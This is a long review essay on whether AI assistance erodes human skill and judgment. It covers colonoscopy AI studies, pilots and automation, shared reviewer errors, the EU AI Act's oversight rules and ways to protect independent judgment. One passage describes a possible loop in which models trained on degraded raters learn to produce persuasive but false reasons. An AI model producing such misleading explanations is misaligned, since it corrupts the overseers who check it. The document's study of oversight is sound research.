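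Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Between week 0 and week 4, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to saying it had taught them to spot false information. The average scores don't support this, though the paper doesn't report separate scores for those 18. In a keyword count of the conversations, expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the same month, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%.

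The researchers also looked for links between the chatbot's style and people's scores on fake items. Starting accuracy was higher where the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and lower where it gave the answer at the outset (−0.31). They tested dozens of such correlations, so a few would look significant by chance. The chatbot may also have talked differently to people who were already good at the task.

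### Experienced doctors before and after an AI tool arrived

Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. They give no explanations from which doctors could learn false rules, but doctors might search less carefully if they expect the tool to find the growths.

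*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then on for some dates and off for others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

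In the three months before they got the AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower, by 31%.

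Lost practice is unlikely to explain such a fast decline, because these doctors had decades of experience and did almost as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy images while an AI tool was running. It is unknown whether that habit carries over to examinations without the tool.

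In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading that they call "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable tool might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows it, because the study didn't measure where doctors put their effort.

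### Whether the Polish doctors really got worse

The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the tool's arrival. The centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. But the study left out screening examinations, so some of the extra patients probably filled slots previously used for screening.

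A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but for age they only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and they didn't know why more than a third of patients had come. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the groups probably remain after these adjustments. Zhou also points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they find.

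The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such tools raise the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. In the second case, the true loss of skill is smaller than 6 percentage points.

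Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. A later American study suggests that the benefit is at least partly real. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that researchers compared 42 veterans' health facilities, chosen at random to receive AI devices, with 97 control facilities. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the devices significantly raised adenoma detection, and doctors at the control facilities presumably had little chance to become dependent on them.

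The decline was also uneven. The figures below cover examinations without AI, and the "after" column shows each centre's totals minus its earlier results.

| Polish centre | Adenomas found before AI | Adenomas found after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors show the same pattern. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. Much of the overall result therefore depends on five people who started high.

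The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If they missed more growths, most were at an earlier stage, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating, which is fair. The study gives some reason to think experts can get worse within months, but it can't separate a change in the doctors from a change in their patients.

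### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, in which 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more. The study measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or larger.

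| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The apparent rise among inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Six doctors ended lower than they started, five ended higher and two ended about the same.

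These results make a large lasting loss unlikely but do not exclude a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range narrowly rules out a decline as steep as the Polish estimate, but it includes a drop of about five points. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 mm, which are the ones AI tools most help doctors find.

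The inexperienced doctors' unchanged score isn't entirely reassuring either. About 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases, and doctors early in their careers might improve over that time anyway. If AI had slowed their learning, their scores could have stayed the same, which would be a case of never-skilling. But some of these doctors may have had little left to gain, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

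The experienced doctors may have kept their skill because they never relied on the tool. It didn't improve their detection, and the Norwegian doctors had to switch it on themselves, whereas the Polish tool came on automatically. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such tools. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors stopped using the tool because its false alarms distracted them. With so few interviews, this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that doctors with access to AI can rely on it to very different degrees.

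Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might become less attentive while they use AI routinely and recover once they stop. This would also fit the news study, in which people did worse straight after using the chatbot than at the start of the next session.

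### Three years of mixed use

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation less convincing. It followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matching patients on recorded characteristics. They also tracked each group of doctors with a running total that shows whether detection is drifting above or below its expected level.

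Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived later found them more often without AI, and the others showed no significant change. If mixing aided and unaided work is enough to weaken attention, some decline should have appeared. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could have hidden a loss.

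*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because none of the doctors in the study worked entirely without AI. The editorial notes that the results come from one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI. It also mistakenly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

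Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying pattern in the Japanese results. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in examinations without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with small, harmless growths while they miss dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers were about 2 cm across on average, too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. The reply is plausible, but if the matching failed to balance cancers, it may have failed to balance adenomas too. A change in these unmeasured differences over the three years could have affected the trend in unaided detection.

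The three studies differ in both design and result.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | All levels except novices |
| Time covered | 3 months before and 3 months after AI arrived | About 10 months between first and last phase for experienced doctors, 17 for the others | 3 years |
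| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI use | After AI was gone | In rooms without AI |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | No decline, and a rise among strong detectors |

None of these studies clearly showed inexperienced doctors, or doctors with low detection rates, getting better at working alone after using AI. The two Polish centres with low starting rates didn't improve, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant gain once the AI was gone, and the Japanese doctors with low rates stayed about the same. A 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, cited by Okumura and colleagues, may contradict this. Its title reports that AI in early training improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

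Reading only about the Polish study gives a more alarming picture than the research as a whole supports. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI, but it calls the Polish result an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese studies make it more likely that any loss among experienced doctors is small, temporary or limited to certain settings.

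### Evidence from other work

There is less long-run evidence from other professions. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the colonoscopy doctors, who kept practising, the accountants had stopped doing these tasks altogether. The system wasn't AI and the result doesn't concern misleading reasons, but it shows that people can lose skills they stop using.

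Surveys have reached many more people than these studies, but they measure people's impressions of their work and skills. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI, and the workers often reported putting less effort into thinking. But someone may make less effort because the task has become easier, and still be able to do it alone. In a 2026 survey that Lenharo cites, 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This shows that the concern is common, but not that they have lost skills. People's impressions can also be too favourable. In the news study, some people felt they were learning while average scores fell.

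Employers could learn more from records of how staff perform with and without AI, but simple comparisons would mislead them because, as Greengrass points out, people tend to get more help with harder cases. A doctor who uses AI heavily and later performs badly may just have had more difficult patients. A fair comparison would measure how people perform without AI on cases of similar difficulty.

### The study that nobody seems to have done

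No published study seems to have given people correct answers over months while varying whether the explanations were sound. The colonoscopy tools gave no explanations, and the news chatbot gave explanations of unknown quality. The long-run evidence can therefore show how AI help affects attention and practice, but not whether people gradually absorb false rules from it.

A better study could follow the news study's design, but with a chatbot whose verdicts are always right and the same four groups as in the architecture experiment. Scores at the start of each session would show which effects of earlier sessions had lasted. The study would need many more people or much longer tests. If scores varied as much as they did in the news study, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' changes over a month would take about 800 people per group. Most of that variation comes from testing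 each person on only four items, so a study with a 40-item test would need far fewer people.

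## What this means for people who oversee AI systems

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. That person has to notice when a case is unusual, judge it independently of the AI, and override the AI if it is wrong. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes oversight as the ability to notice, question and intervene.

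Lost practice and wrong rules interfere with oversight in different ways. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's assessments of moles. If she is out of practice, a dangerous mole with smooth edges may still strike her as odd, but she takes longer to work out why and may not trust herself enough to overrule the AI. If she has learned from the AI's explanations that only ragged edges mean cancer, the same mole looks harmless to her, so she sees no reason to overrule the AI. She also has no warning that her rule is wrong, whereas a doctor who is out of practice may know it and ask a colleague.

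Overriding also takes time and authority, which a reviewer can lack however good her judgment is.

### Why automation leaves people with the harder work

The worry about lost practice is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants where computers handled routine control and people stayed on to watch them and take over in an emergency. Operators who no longer control a plant by hand lose the fine timing that the work needs, but they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

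People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators can check the details only if they can follow the computer's methods and keep up with its speed. A misleading explanation would undermine even that check, because the operator would be following reasoning that doesn't support the decision.

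Bainbridge's paper presented an argument rather than experimental evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends that argument to AI systems that carry out whole tasks. It adds that experts can rely on these systems too much just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. Part of its evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, which looks less worrying given the later Norwegian and Japanese studies.

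### What happened to pilots' skills

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, so their skills are a useful test of Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off.

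The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 navigated through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more of these errors (a correlation of .56).

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults.

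| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but for the first two faults, about a third didn't compare the suspect instrument with the others. In the altimeter fault, all five pilots who skipped this check strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who made it. The pilots' ability to notice faults therefore seems to have held up better than their ability to work out what was wrong and act on it.

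These results fit the idea that mental skills fade faster than hand skills. But the study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar ones.

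Manual skills can also fade. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so the test can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often.

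*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6–12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12–24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the automated systems work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight controls and engines. Half of the pilots struggled to program and verify a holding pattern, but this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Pilots were also sometimes wrong about what they had done, so people who oversee AI systems may not be reliable judges of their own competence.

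Airlines can make it difficult for pilots to practice manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press article, lists restrictive company policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the possible causes of fading skills.

These findings apply best to people who watch an AI work and step in occasionally. A doctor who judges every case herself before seeing the AI's opinion gets regular practice, though she can still learn a wrong rule from its explanations.

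### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI

A reviewer improves safety only by catching faults that the AI misses. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI inspects machine parts and misses 30% of the faulty ones. A reviewer then inspects every part and also misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, she misses 30% of the AI's 30%, so 9% of faulty parts get past both. If she has adopted the AI's rule and misses exactly the same faults, 30% get past both. In general:

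share of faults that pass both = share the AI misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

The table adds a reviewer who is out of practice but still judges independently.

| Reviewer | Faults she misses | Faults that pass both | How often she and the AI agree on a faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 9% | 58% |
| Independent but out of practice | 45% | 13.5% | 52% |
| Has adopted the AI's rule | 30% | 30% | 100% |

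The reviewer with the AI's rule lets through more than twice as many faults as the one who is out of practice, but she does better on a test of unaided accuracy. Her score is the same as when she judged independently, and in some cases a reviewer's score could even rise. If a beginner who misses 40% of faults learns the AI's rule and then misses only 30%, her own accuracy has improved, but the share of faults that both she and the AI miss has risen from 12% to 30%.

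Records from daily work would be even more misleading. The reviewer and the AI now always agree about faulty parts, which a manager may take as a sign that both are reliable. If the company assumes the reviewer is always right, the AI's measured success at finding faults rises from 70% to 100%. The faults that both miss don't appear in the records until the parts fail. The change would show up only in the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches, which falls from 70% to zero. To measure that share, someone has to know from another source which faults the AI missed.

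Real cases fall between these extremes. Some faults are hard for anyone to see, so even an independent reviewer will miss some of the same faults as the AI. Few people adopt a rule completely. If the AI misses 30% of faults and the reviewer misses 65% of those, 19.5% of all faults get past both.

The mistakes a reviewer picks up also depend on whether the AI's explanations are faithful. If an explanation is faithful but unsound, the AI uses the bad rule it states, and a reviewer who adopts that rule will tend to make the AI's mistakes. If the AI made up the reason afterwards, a reviewer who adopts the stated rule will make mistakes that follow from it and may not match the AI's. Her own accuracy would then probably fall, which a test could detect.

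There is some evidence that people take on an AI's way of judging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians guessed the model's criteria and adopted them without meaning to. In Vicente and Matute's earlier experiments with tissue samples, people also repeated the AI's particular error when they worked alone, but they had picked it up from wrong labels.

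### When the people who train AI become worse judges

People who influence what AI systems learn, such as the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, could create a feedback loop. Raters who see many plausible but false reasons might get worse at telling good reasons from bad ones and start rating bad ones higher. Training would then make the model produce more bad reasons for the raters to see.

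Researchers have observed parts of this loop. The experiment by Wen and colleagues has faults, but it supports the step in which ratings lead to more persuasive text.

The idea that misleading explanations make people worse raters is mostly conjecture. In the architecture experiment, people who had seen misleading explanations described the styles less well than people who had seen only answers, but nobody asked them to judge other explanations. Even if raters' judgment did decline, a model might not change noticeably, because developers combine many people's ratings and also use other kinds of training.

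Combining ratings helps only if raters make different mistakes. Suppose each of 11 raters prefers the worse of two reasons 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If all 11 have learned the same false rule from the same model, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces comes closest to showing a full loop. An AI amplified one group's slight bias and passed some of it on to another group. But the researchers didn't train another AI on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show a bias growing from round to round.

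A similar loop could affect the people who build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that if AI takes over more of AI research, human researchers could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to find errors. The paper does not report any observed cases of this.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The main rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers, which develop the systems, must enable overseers to:

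- understand a system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

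As of December 2026, neither rule applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes this year's amendments, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's list covers noticing, judging and overriding, but the Act doesn't define the competence overseers need. Vicente and Matute criticize current laws on AI oversight in general for the same omission. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

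Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act makes only providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control some of its causes, such as workload. The Act doesn't explain how to create that awareness, so providers may just add a warning notice. This requirement would also be hard to enforce, because a single wrong decision doesn't prove that the overseer was biased, and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

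An earlier opinion from the European Parliament, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, warned that people could "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The final Act mentions automation bias but doesn't repeat that explanation.

The Act could hardly list the skills needed for every job, because it covers fields as different as schools and border control. Technical standards may supply more detail, but the European standard on human oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025).

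Shared mistakes make the lack of a definition more serious. If an employer tested overseers' unaided accuracy, the reviewer who had adopted the AI's rule would pass. The same problem affects Article 14's safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt certain uses in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The second person adds little protection if both tend to make the same mistakes.

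Teaching overseers how a system works may not be enough either. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested text containing spelling or grammar errors. Some watched a video about how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. This is tentative, because a pilot test with eight people had suggested the opposite.

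### Whether people still need these skills

Letting some skills decline may be reasonable. In the parts example, suppose a better AI misses only 5% of faults. Even if the reviewer catches none of those, only 5% get through, fewer than the 9% that got past the weaker AI and an independent reviewer. An independent reviewer would reduce the 5% to 1.5%, but this may not justify years of training unless missed faults have serious consequences. An airline might likewise accept that its pilots navigate less well without a flight computer if the computer almost never fails.

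That argument assumes people know that the AI still misses only 5%. Its accuracy could fall when the parts or materials change, and a reviewer who judges by the AI's rule couldn't tell. Someone, though not every reviewer, needs a way to find faults without relying on the AI, such as laboratory tests or a small group of experts who stay in practice.

Overseers also have to decide what counts as a fault. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes knowing what to want from the skill of checking output, and argues that lack of practice mainly threatens the checking skill. The two may be harder to separate than the paper suggests, because a convincing false reason can also change what someone regards as good work.

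In mathematics, a program called a *proof checker* can already replace the human judge of each step. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. If an AI tested three values of x and declared the lowest result the minimum, the checker would reject the argument, however well written it was.

People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants the smallest value of x + 2/x for positive x, but the formal statement allows only whole numbers. The checker will rightly accept a proof that the answer is 3, although the smallest value over all positive numbers is about 2.83. The checker also doesn't verify any plain-language explanation the AI writes alongside the proof, so readers can still learn a false reason for a true theorem. And many decisions that need oversight, such as diagnoses and asylum claims,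 can't be settled by a formal proof.

Other AI systems can help people check in these less formal areas. In the parts example, a second AI that independently missed 30% of faults would cut the share that gets through from 30% to 9%, as the human reviewer did, without getting tired. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that machines may sometimes be suitable overseers, but argue that people have a practical judgment that can't be reduced to rules. For example, a military system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a moral reason not to attack him.

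Their claim that AI can't match this judgment is hard to accept in general, because machine-learning systems already do many things that nobody can write down the rules for. Their claim that only people can take responsibility for a decision is more convincing. But someone who only repeats an AI's reasoning is poorly placed to take that responsibility.

Two AI checkers may also make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from similar data, so someone has to choose checkers that fail in different ways. When the checkers disagree, a person may have to decide between them, perhaps with a plausible reason on each side. Two independent checkers that each miss 30% of faults would disagree on 42% of the faulty parts. AI checkers could greatly reduce how many cases need human judgment, but the remaining cases would often be the hard ones. The people deciding them would have had little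 practice on easy ones.

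## Ways to protect independent judgment

Whether people review all of an AI's answers or only the hard ones, they need judgment that the AI hasn't weakened. Researchers and doctors have suggested several ways to protect it, but most address only one of three harms: accepting a bad reason, learning a wrong rule from it, or losing practice.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings cost almost nothing, so many organisations will probably try them first. They aim to reduce acceptance of the AI's answers, since Verification Learning Theory predicts that people who doubt an AI will check it more. Vicente and Matute tested warnings with their tissue-sample task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). People judged 60 samples with labels from a pretend AI that always got one type of sample wrong, then judged 25 without it.

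In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The other two experiments compared a general warning about AI errors and bias with no warning. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but had no AI help. The table shows errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

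| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | Told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | Warned | 17% | about 14% |
| Second | Not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third (243 people) | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warned, no AI help | 4% | 6% |

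Warned people always made fewer errors than unwarned people who used the AI. The statistical support is strongest in the second experiment, where the warning reduced errors across both phases (p = .005). In the first experiment, the difference was not significant once people worked alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the groups given those two messages never differed significantly.

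In the third experiment, people who had been warned still made eight times as many errors with the AI as people working without it. Once everyone worked alone, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. This is weak evidence that the warning protected people's judgment, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

The warnings in the first experiment did not make people reject correct labels. But Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias lowered trust in a fair model.

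These participants knew the correct rule, so a little doubt was enough for them to catch a wrong label. Someone who gets right answers with false reasons instead needs a warning that the reason may be false even when the answer is right. None of the studies described here tested such a warning.

### Explaining why a tempting answer is wrong

Better explanations could help people learn the right rule. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with one that people are likely to make. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, such as a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

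In one study, an AI suggested pilates for a woman, and an ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers predicted what many people would choose using a model trained on earlier participants' choices.

The 628 participants made five choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

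| Help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a comparison with the AI's | 43% |
| AI's choice compared with a likely human choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that compared the AI's choice with a likely human choice than from ordinary explanations (corrected p = .02). The difference was less than half a question on a five-question test, which people took right after practice. The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored near chance or kept picking the same exercise, apparently only from the groups with AI. This could have raised those groups' averages.

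Contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with the one a person would likely make, did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. Participants followed about 58% of its wrong suggestions whether they saw a contrastive explanation or an ordinary one. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its choice with an even worse one, which made the AI's choice look good.

A false contrast might do more harm than an ordinary false reason, because it could present a reader's sound rule as a common mistake. The method also requires developers to find out what people tend to get wrong. Buçinca and colleagues checked the explanations by hand, which they say would be impractical on a large scale.

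### Giving feedback along with explanations

In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, people given AI explanations performed better with the AI when they also received outcome feedback. The estimated difference was 0.60 standard deviations (credible interval 0 to 0.94), but only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

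These comparisons span different studies and measure how people perform with an AI, not what they can do alone. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found some support for their view that feedback teaches people when to trust the AI. People learned over time to follow a better-performing AI if they had useful signals.

To protect people from learning a wrong rule, feedback would also have to include a correct reason from a source other than the AI. Someone has to write that reason, and in many jobs people learn the right answer months later or never.

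### Leaving out the explanation or showing evidence

If an AI's reasons are unreliable, hiding them is the simplest way to stop people learning false rules from them. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answers later described the styles better than people who had also seen misleading explanations. But hiding reasons removes the good ones too, and people can no longer spot a wrong answer by noticing that the argument for it is weak.

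Another option is to show the evidence and let people interpret it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty and two documents people could open on the same screen. One claim was that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. The documents showed that this came from a distorted quotation, and that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy within three years.

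One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Group | People who opened every document | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
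| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the evidence, but the explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the AI. That may be because these explanations quoted the documents, which made mistakes easier to spot. Warren and colleagues did not test people's judgment afterwards, so their results don't show whether people learn more from reading evidence than from reading a rationale.

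Putting the documents on the same screen probably mattered. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time.

Evidence takes time to read, and a misleading selection of it can be as persuasive as a false reason. Some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, even though the researchers had removed all source names. A beginner may also not know what to look for, such as which features in a photograph show a building's style.

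### Making people do some of the work

Some systems make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them in practice and may make them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which answering first reduced overreliance, though people disliked it.

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not make people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions. They followed 59% of them, about the same share as in the other groups. They also felt less competent than people who saw the advice before choosing. Buçinca's team suspects that people find an explanation especially persuasive when it tells them why their own answer is inferior. If so, answering first would offer little protection against a misleading reason that appears afterwards. But it leaves a record of what people would have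 decided alone, which an employer could use to monitor their judgment.

Another approach is to give people tasks they can't complete by copying. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people develop judgment by attempting, failing and revising, so an assistant should leave those steps to them. The assistant could offer a counterexample instead of an answer, or point out an ambiguity in a question without resolving it.

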